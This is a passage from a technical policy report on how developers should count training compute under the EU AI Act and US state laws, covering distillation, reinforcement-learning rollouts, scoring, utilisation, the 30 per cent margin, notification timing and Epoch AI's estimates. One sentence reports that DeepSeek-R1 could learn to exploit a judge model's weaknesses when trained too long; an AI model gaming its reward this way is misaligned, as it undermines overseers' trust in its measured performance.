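The Commission exempts the compute used to train the teacher, which it calls the parent model. But the teacher must also run a forward pass over the student's training text, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token. If the example model's developer had used the 200-billion-parameter generator as a teacher for all 18 trillion tokens, these passes would have taken 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding pre-training brings the total to 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP, even without any synthetic text. In general, a teacher three times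 the student's size uses as much compute on its forward passes as the student uses in training.

The Commission doesn't state whether the teacher's forward passes count, but the stronger case is for counting them. The passes contribute to the student's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test, and the teacher's output probabilities are data that a model generated, usually in private. The exemption for distillation also mentions only the compute used to train the teacher. A provider could still argue that the Commission's list of exemptions gives only examples and that the one for distillation implicitly covers all the teacher's compute. A provider whose classification depends on this should count the passes or ask the AI Office.

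Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's passes because they consider its probabilities specific to the student's training. That is true if the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it. But if the teacher processes a fixed set of documents, its probabilities don't depend on the student, and the developer could save them and reuse them to train another student with the same vocabulary. The reuse test that Erben and colleagues apply to synthetic text should therefore exempt these probabilities. Their rule would also let a developer lower its reported compute by training on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. They describe distillation as a question that needs further work.

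Two of the Commission's rules also conflict if the student starts from some of its teacher's weights. The Commission exempts the compute used to train a teacher but counts the compute used to produce existing weights. Counting the teacher's training compute seems right here, because it produced weights that the student reuses.

### How much a student's compute leaves out

According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a much larger model, Behemoth. When Meta announced the models in April 2025, it reported that Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and Maverick, the medium-sized model, had 17 billion.

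Training Maverick on one token therefore takes about 102 billion operations, while Behemoth needs 576 billion to calculate the probabilities for that token. For text on which Behemoth acted as the teacher, a provider that counted only Maverick's training would report 15 per cent of the combined operations. Training Behemoth itself on a token takes 1.7 trillion operations, 17 times as many as training Maverick.

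Epoch AI notes that Maverick was technically "codistilled", meaning the teacher and student trained together. A single forward pass can then both help train the teacher and provide probabilities for the student. The Commission exempts the teacher's training, but its general test would include work that improves the student, so it is unclear how a provider should count that pass.

Meta used two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, as teachers for Llama 3.2 1B. At 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, training the teachers took about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much as training the student. The student is less capable than its teachers, so adding their compute to its total would greatly overstate its abilities. But its own compute alone understates them, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate a figure in between.

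New York's legislators first tried to avoid that calculation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its final training run cost more than $5 million in compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so the example model's pre-training would cost about $5.3 million. If its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, the law would have covered it even though its pre-training used less than a tenth of the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

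The law defined distillation broadly enough to include training on text generated by a larger model, but only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities". Developers and regulators could easily have disagreed about whether a model met that condition. A developer using another company's closed model would also have had to find out whether that model qualified as a frontier model.

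Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation rule. On the most natural reading, the state laws therefore do not cover a student model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even if its teacher used far more than 10^26. The European presumption of systemic risk would apply to that student, but not to one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

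## Reinforcement-learning rollouts

During reinforcement learning, the example model generated 6 trillion tokens of rollouts (attempts at tasks), and its developer trained it on 2 trillion of them. Pre-training and synthetic data had already brought the total to 9.16 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 8.4 × 10^23 below the European threshold. The model's legal status therefore depends on how much of the reinforcement learning the provider has to count.

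### One cycle, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3 to make R1-Zero, and then made R1 in several further stages. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thinks R1 may have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning on language models published that year, so its training cycle is a reasonable guide to others.

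The cycle starts with the model generating several attempts at each question. R1-Zero generated 16 per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, a length limit that DeepSeek later doubled. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters.

The developer then scores the attempts. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and for a programming task it can run the code against tests. Essays and other open-ended answers usually need another model to judge them. If that model is the same size as the one in training, reading the attempts takes another 2N operations per token.

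DeepSeek's software adjusts each attempt's score by subtracting the average score for the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, so wrong attempts also contribute to training. If all 16 attempts get the same score, their adjusted scores are zero and the group provides no information about which answers are better. Developers may discard such groups.

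Next, the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model being trained, processes the attempts, which takes another 2N operations per token. The software uses the reference model's probabilities to penalise the model being trained for diverging too far from it. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 updates.

Finally, the software updates the weights, which takes 6N operations for each token used in training. The updated model then writes the next set of attempts.

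### The example model's total

For the example model, generation and weight updates take equal amounts of compute:

Generation: C = 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Weight updates: C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP, but counting only weight updates would include just half of it. The model's running total would then be exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the European presumption applies only above that figure. Including generation brings the running total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

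The example sets the reference and scoring passes to zero for simplicity, but in practice they can matter. A reference model of the same size, run over the 2 trillion training tokens, would add 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A scoring model of the same size, run over all 6 trillion tokens, would add 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, they would bring the reinforcement-learning total to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

If a developer counts only weight updates, the share of compute it misses depends on how many tokens it generates for each one it trains on. With k generated tokens per training token, weight updates make up 3/(3 + k) of the total. A developer that trains once on every token it generates would therefore report 75 per cent of its compute, and one that generates ten tokens for each one it trains on would report 23 per cent.

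### Why generation counts

Erben and colleagues argue for counting generation as training compute, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. At each position, its neural network suggested moves, and a search program explored where they might lead. The search found a better move than the network's first suggestion, and training adjusted the network towards that move.

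Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. Counting only the weight updates would therefore have included less than 0.2 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues' rules include all of it, because the positions depended on the network's state at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

That argument is weaker for language models, whose attempts are easier to reuse. DeepSeek distilled several smaller models from R1. *DeepTrans* (2025) first fine-tuned its translation model on 4,000 translations that R1 had written. DeepSeek also used a checkpoint from the middle of R1's training to generate several answers to each of many questions, and kept about 600,000 correct ones for ordinary fine-tuning. It is unclear under the reuse test whether those answers count as rollouts or are excluded as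 a reusable dataset.

The Commission's guidelines avoid this difficulty. They never mention rollouts, but their general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A model trained by reinforcement learning improves because some of its attempts turn out better than others, so the compute used to generate the attempts clearly contributes. The rule on synthetic data leads to the same result, since rollouts are model-generated text that developers usually keep private.

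A provider could reasonably leave out generation when comparing its model with the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, to which the narrower definition applies.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois name reinforcement learning, and the natural reading includes the compute used to generate attempts, because reinforcement learning can't take place without them. Suppose a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 4 × 10^24 for generating attempts and 4 × 10^24 for weight updates. Its total would be 1.03 × 10^26, which is above the states' threshold. If it left out generation, it would calculate 9.9 × 10^25 and conclude that the laws did not apply.

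### Discarded attempts

The example model's provider discarded 4 trillion of the 6 trillion tokens. Generating the discarded tokens took 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission counts compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, so the provider should include this compute. Erben and colleagues, however, exclude any computation whose outputs never become inputs to a weight update. Read literally, this exclusion would reduce the reinforcement-learning total from 1.68 × 10^24 to 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP.

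The exclusion fits badly with their treatment of AlphaGo Zero, where they count the whole search, including moves the program evaluated but never played. A developer can't know which attempts will be useful until it has generated and scored them. Some discarded attempts also affect training directly. If a developer scores 16 attempts and trains on the best four and the worst four, the other eight still count toward the average score that the software compares the kept attempts to.

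If a developer abandons a stretch of reinforcement learning and returns to an earlier checkpoint, it can leave the steps after that checkpoint out of its reported compute, as it could in pre-training, provided it doesn't reuse the rollouts from those steps. DeepSeek found that if it trained R1 for too long with a model as the judge, R1 could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so it used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage. A developer that discovers this problem late might return to an earlier checkpoint.

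### Scoring by another model

The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, but does not mention the compute used to run one in that exclusion. Scoring also isn't "purely diagnostic", because the scores determine how the weights change. A provider should therefore count the scoring passes under the general rule.

Judge models can use more compute than the rest of the cycle. If a judge with 200 billion active parameters processed all 6 trillion of the example model's tokens, it would perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations, compared with 1.68 × 10^24 for generation and weight updates together. It would perform even more if it wrote out its reasoning. When DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to check answers for its fine-tuning data, it prompted the model to explain its analysis before giving a verdict.

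Scoring occupied between a third and a half of the chips in two small research projects. *DeepTrans* used 8 of its 16 chips to run DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the other 8 to train the translation model. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) used a third of its chips for a frozen scoring model in four experiments and half in the fifth. Scoring's share of operations may be quite different from its share of chips.

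Some reinforcement-learning methods also train a value model, which predicts the score an attempt will get. DeepSeek instead compared attempts within a group, partly to save memory and computation. The Commission excludes auxiliary models, including value functions, from the compute a developer must report. If the example model's developer had trained a value model of the same size on the same 2 trillion tokens, it would have used another 8.4 × 10^23 operations that it would not have had to report.

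### Tools and simulators

Scoring programs often run on ordinary processors (CPUs). DeepSeek ran its code tests and answer checks in a separate module that didn't need a model loaded in the AI chips' memory. These tests and checks were slow, so the software ran them while the AI chips worked on other attempts.

The general rule seems to cover this computation, since the checks help improve the model, but the amount is usually tiny. Suppose the example model's developer kept 100,000 processor cores busy for 30 days, each performing 50 billion floating-point operations a second. That would be 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the model's reinforcement-learning compute. Real code tests would add much less, because most programs spend little of their time on floating-point arithmetic. A provider can make a similar rough calculation, record it and leave this computation out of the total.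 Simulators that run on GPUs, such as detailed physics models, need a proper estimate.

Tools add far more compute through the text they return. When a model searches the web or runs a program, it has to process the result, at 2N operations per token. If the developer then trains on that attempt, the returned text also goes through the forward and backward passes, at about 6N per token, even if the software doesn't train the model to predict it. If the example model had processed one token of tool output for every token it generated, its reinforcement learning would have taken 3.36 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the original figure. A provider that counts only the tokens its model generated will miss this compute.

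Ordinary prompts matter much less. DeepSeek's mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens, while the worked answers it kept for fine-tuning averaged about 6,000.

### Conversations with paying users

A provider can also train a released model on its conversations with customers, using their ratings or reactions as scores. The compute used for the weight updates counts, because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the model's lifecycle. It is less clear whether the provider must also count the compute used to generate the model's answers.

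Suppose the example model generates 500 billion tokens a day for customers, and after 60 days its provider trains it on the best 1 per cent of those tokens. Generating all 30 trillion tokens took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the selected 300 billion took 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training on them takes 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule on discarded samples covers samples that a developer generates in order to find the best ones. This provider generated the answers because customers asked for them, so the rule does not seem to require counting all 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times as much as the original reinforcement learning. Recital 111 also refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and answering customers has a different purpose. A cautious provider could include the answers it trained on, which would add very little.

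The provider should count the compute for any extra answers it generates for training, for example when it generates eight replies to a question and shows the customer one. The Commission could usefully make this explicit, because otherwise a developer could move much of its reinforcement learning into a free or heavily discounted product and classify the generation as customer service.

Customers may also supply only the prompts. Some of the prompts DeepSeek used to train its reward model came from users who had agreed to share their data. A prompt written by a person takes no compute to produce, so only the model's computation on it counts.

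### Why chip-hours mislead

A hardware-based estimate automatically includes the hours spent generating text, but the usual utilisation range of 20 to 60 per cent comes from training. Text generation usually achieves much lower utilisation.

A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the active weights from memory for each one. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so a chip generating a single answer performs at most about 3.35 trillion operations a second, or 0.3 per cent of its peak speed. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

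Developers improve utilisation by generating many answers at once. With 64 answers, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 22 per cent, but actual utilisation is lower because the chip also has to read stored information about the earlier tokens in each answer, which takes longer as the answers grow. Mixture-of-experts models need more simultaneous answers to reach the same utilisation, because different tokens use different weights. Towards the end of a batch, most of the hardware can be nearly idle while a few very long answers finish. DeepSeek shortened this wait by having the model guess several tokens ahead and then check them together.

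Suppose the example model's developer achieved 40 per cent utilisation in the weight updates and 10 per cent in generation. On H100s, the updates would take 590,000 chip-hours and generation 2.36 million, although both involve the same number of operations. Applying 40 per cent to all 2.95 million hours would give 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the correct figure.

It's safer to multiply 2N by the number of tokens processed, as recorded in the generation software's logs. A provider that prefers chip-hours should measure utilisation separately for each stage. If the same chips switch between stages, as DeepSeek's did, the provider also needs to know when each stage began and ended.

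Reserved time is a smaller source of error. In one of the five *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning* experiments, the developers reserved chips for 13 per cent more time than the training steps took. In the other four, the difference was between 1 and 9 per cent.

### How large a share reinforcement learning takes

DeepSeek has since published its chip-hours for R1 in *Nature*, and they suggest a much smaller share for post-training than the 20 per cent Erben and colleagues estimated.

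R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1's own training took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, or 41,000 chip-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000, for a total of about 147,000. DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the DeepSeek paper quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), so the additional work for R1 made up about 5 per cent of the combined hours.

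The difference in utilisation can't explain the gap between 5 and 20 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, so post-training would have needed about 8.2 × 10^23 to make up 20 per cent of the total. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 5.2 × 10^23 operations in 147,000 chip-hours. With 8-bit arithmetic, they would have needed 78 per cent utilisation. They averaged 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak in pre-training, or 23 per cent according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which assumes a slower version of the chip.

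The published settings allow a separate check on R1-Zero. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts. If every attempt had reached the maximum length, the model would have written 211 billion tokens. Generation, reference passes and weight updates together take 10N operations per token, and DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters:

C = 10 × (37 × 10^9) × (2.11 × 10^11) = 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP

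That is 2.4 per cent of the pre-training compute. Attention over such long texts might triple the figure to about 7 per cent, but most attempts were probably far shorter than the limit. If attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5 per cent of the pre-training compute, and the chips would have run at about 4 per cent of their 16-bit peak, compared with 35 per cent in pre-training.

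The 20 per cent estimate is much too high unless DeepSeek's published hours and settings leave out a large part of the work. The same is true of Epoch AI's similar figure for R1-Zero, a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

| Model | What the estimate compares | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuning with pre-training | About 1% | Erben and colleagues, from published settings and an assumed batch size |
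| OpenAI's o1 | Reasoning training with GPT-4o's pre-training | Probably under 10% | Epoch AI's best guess |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Post-training with all training | About 20% | Erben and colleagues, before DeepSeek published its hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chip-hours added for R1 with all chip-hours | About 5% | DeepSeek's published hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with pre-training | At most 2.4% before attention | Calculated from DeepSeek's published settings |

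The smaller the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning, the worse total compute is as a guide to what reinforcement learning adds. If R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics took only a few per cent as much compute as pre-training, a developer could make a similar improvement to a model well below the reporting threshold without bringing it much closer to that threshold.

R1's share is a poor guide to newer models. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimated for reasoning training in 2025, a developer that started by using 5 per cent as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training would use equal amounts within four to seven months. The example model's reinforcement learning takes 22 per cent as much compute as its pre-training, well above R1's share. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed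 information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They said they needed more technical detail before they could give definitive guidance on this kind of training.

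## Preparing the figure: total, error margin, timing and records

The table shows the example model's total training compute under three readings of the rules. Figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

| Computation | Weight updates only | Updates and rollouts (Erben and colleagues) | Cumulative rule (European Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.56 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
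| Reinforcement learning: weight updates | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | – | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | – | 1.60 |
| Abandoned pre-training run | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **8.40** | **9.24** | **10.84** |

Only the Commission's cumulative rule takes the model past 10^25 FLOP, and only by 8 per cent.

The first column matches the Commission's narrower definition, which does not apply to the 10^25 test. The provider would round 1.084 × 10^25 to two significant figures and report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in its notification.

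Reinforcement learning accounts for 1.68 of the 9.24 in the second column, or 18 per cent. That is within the 20 per cent allowance for small items that Erben and colleagues propose, so the provider could track only pre-training and certify that everything else was small. To certify this honestly, it would need at least a rough estimate of its reinforcement learning compute. That estimate takes a few minutes if the provider has the token counts, so the allowance saves little work.

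Combining the allowance with the Commission's rule would change the result, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data each make up about 15 per cent of the cumulative total, and leaving out either would bring the model below 10^25. The Commission did not adopt the allowance.

### The 30 per cent margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. If the example model's provider reports 1.084 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be from 0.76 to 1.41 × 10^25. A provider could also estimate 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith when the true value is 10^25, since 7.7 × 1.3 is just over 10. With that estimate, it would not have to notify anyone, so the figure would normally stay in its own files.

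At the other end, an estimate has to reach 1.43 × 10^25 before its whole 30 per cent range is above the threshold. If an estimate with the full margin of error is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model's actual compute could be on either side of the threshold. All three of the example model's totals are in that band.

The margin is also lopsided, because it is a percentage of the reported figure instead of the true one. A provider can report up to 23 per cent less than the true value or up to 43 per cent more and stay within the margin.

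The margin should not justify reporting 8.40 × 10^24, the total for weight updates, even though it is wide enough to cover the difference between the Commission's two definitions. Adding 30 per cent to that total gives 1.092 × 10^25, slightly more than the cumulative total. But the Commission allows the margin because providers may struggle to make precise estimates, particularly before training ends, and this provider already has a better estimate. The threshold in Article 51(2) also has no margin.

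### What to do near the threshold

A careful provider decides which computation counts, makes its best estimate of each item, and then works out the uncertainty. Suppose the example model's provider knows its pre-training compute to within 3 per cent, and the compute for reinforcement learning and for synthetic data to within 20 per cent each. If all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, the true total could be as low as 9.96 × 10^24 or as high as 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of 1.03 to 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP.

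The model has therefore almost certainly passed the threshold, which the flat 30 per cent margin would not have shown. The provider should still check for errors that affect several items at once. A wrong count of active parameters, for example, would distort the compute estimates for both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

If the range still includes 10^25 after the provider has checked its most uncertain items, notifying is usually safer. A provider that fails to make a required notification risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also designate the model as posing systemic risk. In that case, the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, which may be months before the designation.

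A provider that notifies also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't belong in that class. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better case if its model is 8 per cent above it than if it is ten times above it. The provider should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training techniques. Safety measures don't help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk that the model still poses. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider has to notify it again when the facts change substantially.

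A provider could instead plan a smaller run. Cutting 2 trillion tokens from the example model's pre-training would bring the total down to exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. But to keep the whole 30 per cent range below the threshold, the provider would have to cut about 7.5 trillion of its 18 trillion tokens, a far greater burden than measuring more accurately.

### When notification is due

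Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week period starts then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life.

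For the example model, the deadline depends on when the provider planned the reinforcement learning. Synthetic data and pre-training bring the total to 9.16 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold halfway through reinforcement learning. If the provider planned every stage in advance, it knew before pre-training that the total would be about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and its notification was due no later than about halfway through the 27 days of pre-training.

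If the provider waited for the actual crossing, it would notify much later. Reinforcement learning takes about 15 days on the same 8,192 chips, so a notification two weeks after the halfway point would come about a week after training finished. This is acceptable only if the provider could not have known earlier that it would cross the threshold, for instance because it extended the reinforcement learning at the last minute.

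The guidelines may require notification before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but they don't define "reasonably likely" as a probability. If a provider estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with an uncertainty of 10 per cent, the model could quite easily pass 10^25 but probably won't. Two careful providers could disagree about whether to notify in this case. Erben and colleagues asked regulators for a clear standard of reasonable certainty, which would help here.

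They also describe six points at which a developer learns more about how much compute a model will use:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model and the most compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, approximate parameters and amount of data | Substantial uncertainty |
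| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Plans may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Developer has already committed the money |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute | Too late for preventive action |

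Erben and colleagues' advice on when to notify varies within their report. In the main text, they recommend the fourth point, days to two weeks before training. In the executive summary, they estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before training. Yet they recommend a first notification there when the developer settles its compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". According to their table, developers are usually still running scaling experiments at that stage.

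The difference has little legal effect, because the Act's deadline depends on what the provider knows. A provider that has already settled on a run above 10^25 can't wait for a later point in the table. The Commission's instruction to estimate before the run fits the fourth point best, although a provider that commits its resources a week before training and takes the full two weeks to notify would do so a week into the run. Erben and colleagues also suggest more detailed submissions after training and again once the model is final, since the first notification can't include test results for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

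A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

### Continuous training

The six points assume a single large run with a clear start. Some developers may update a model continuously, adding compute week by week without deciding to start a run above 10^25. Large-scale post-training shortens the timeline, because the developer already has an architecture and may need fewer experiments.

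For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that notification should depend on when the provider commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period, which they don't specify. Suppose a model has reached 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its provider adds 10^23 FLOP a week and approves its compute budget every 13 weeks. The first budget takes the total to 9.3 × 10^24 and the second to 1.06 × 10^25. When the provider approves the second budget, it therefore knows that the model will cross the 10^25 threshold seven weeks later.

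A provider that approved its compute one week at a time would struggle to claim that it didn't know until the final week that it would cross the threshold. The guidelines require it to monitor expected as well as actual compute, and at a steady 10^23 FLOP a week the crossing is easy to predict. A monthly projection of the total would be a sensible minimum for any continuously trained model above about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

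If one company continues training another's model, Erben and colleagues would require notification once it is reasonably certain that the original and added compute together will exceed the threshold. This would cover some modifications below the Commission's one-third limit.

### Records for each phase

The Commission expects providers to document their estimation method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the guidelines don't prescribe a format. Erben and colleagues recommend recording the chips allocated to each phase, the utilisation, the duration, the estimation method and the model's architecture, including how many parameters are active.

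The table below shows a possible summary for the example model. It assumes that the developer did all the work on its own H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and that synthetic data generation achieved the same 10 per cent utilisation as rollout generation.

| Phase | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Active parameters | Tokens | Treatment and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.5 million | 10% | 200 billion (generator) | 4 trillion, of which 1 trillion kept | Count all: data is private |
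| Abandoned run | 880,000 | 40% | 70 billion | 3 trillion | Leave out: new run started from random weights |
| Pre-training | 5.3 million | 40% | 70 billion | 18 trillion | Count |
| Generating rollouts | 2.36 million | 10% | 70 billion | 6 trillion, of which 2 trillion kept | Count all: rollouts improve the model |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 590,000 | 40% | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Count |

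Each entry needs supporting detail. For the hardware, the provider should record the number and type of chips, the peak speed it used, and whether the hours include stoppages. It should note whether it measured the utilisation independently, calculated it from 6ND or assumed it. Token counts should come from the training and generation software's logs and include repeated data, prompts and text returned by tools.

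The provider should record which parts of the training data came from people, which it generated and with what model, and which it bought. It should also keep any supplier's statement about the compute used to generate data with these records. For each item left out of the total, the provider should estimate the compute, name the rule it relied on and keep the evidence. For the abandoned run, the evidence could be the configuration file showing that the new run started from random weights.

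Every version of the estimate is also worth keeping, with its date, because the two-week deadline depends on when the provider knew that the model would pass the threshold, and a single final figure can't show that. Early versions should include the shortest and longest expected training times, the expected rate of hardware failures and the results of scaling experiments. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's paper on Llama 3 as a good example of such documentation, although it lacks a specific timetable and full information on the training data.

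### Official forms and requests

Providers must submit notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They use the same platform to report serious incidents and to ask the Commission to reassess a model it has designated.

The guidelines call for little compute information in a notification beyond the total and the estimation method. Erben and colleagues wanted notifications to include evidence the regulator could use to check the estimate, such as the number and type of chips for each phase, expected utilisation, numerical precision, dataset size and planned duration. A provider that keeps the records described above could attach most of this evidence voluntarily.

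The more detailed form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign the Code keep documentation for each model, for which the EU has published a standard form. They must update it, keep old versions, and generally answer requests for it within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Under the Code's text, as published by the law firm Sidley, the AI Office can obtain information from the form only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only strictly necessary items.

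The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. It does not list training compute among the subjects. However, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. A provider whose estimate is just below 10^25 will find it hard to show that it did this check unless it has kept the calculation.

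## What outside estimators such as Epoch AI can establish

The AI Office can ask a provider for its calculation, but everyone else has to work from what developers have published or unintentionally revealed. Epoch AI uses this information to estimate training compute for most well-known models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, its database has a training compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38 per cent.

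### Sources and counting rules

If a developer has published its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. If not, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's parameter count and training tokens, because estimating from chips and hours usually requires a guess at utilisation. It uses the hardware method when it lacks those details about the model. For closed models, it often has to infer the inputs from indirect evidence, such as a company's announcement of a new cluster and the dates the cluster was in use.

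Epoch AI bases some estimates on training cost. For Mistral Large, it combined the known cost with the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. Anthropic's comments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were vaguer and suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI turned into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A range this wide is reasonable, since at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $30 million buys about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $90 million buys 6.4 × 10^25.

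Epoch AI's counting rules differ from the European ones. Epoch AI counts the pre-training of any existing model that a developer builds on. Its documentation is inconsistent about fine-tuning. One page puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but another defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. Epoch AI has a separate fine-tuning figure for only 7 per cent of models.

Even with perfect information, Epoch AI would record 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model if it counted only pre-training, or at most 9.24 × 10^24 if it added all the reinforcement learning. Neither figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which brings the total under the European rules to 1.084 × 10^25. An outside estimate could therefore be correct under Epoch AI's rules and still wrongly place the model below the European threshold.

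### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives most records one of three grades, each with a 90 per cent interval. The last column of the table shows how high an estimate must be for its whole interval to lie above the European threshold.

| Grade | Interval | Typical evidence | Estimate needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Everything reported, or only utilisation assumed | 3 × 10^25 |
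| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An important detail missing | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Leaks, partial hardware details or benchmark scores | 3.1 × 10^26 |

For example, MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one chip but did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate fourfold.

Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports. The estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range of 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so wide that the model could have almost any legal status. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, however, Epoch AI uses different labels and calls the same estimate "low-precision", the middle of three grades.

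### An open model: Llama 2-70B

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B for both methods. It used 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s, and it trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, each seen once. Epoch AI assumed 40 per cent utilisation:

From hardware: C = 1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

From architecture: C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

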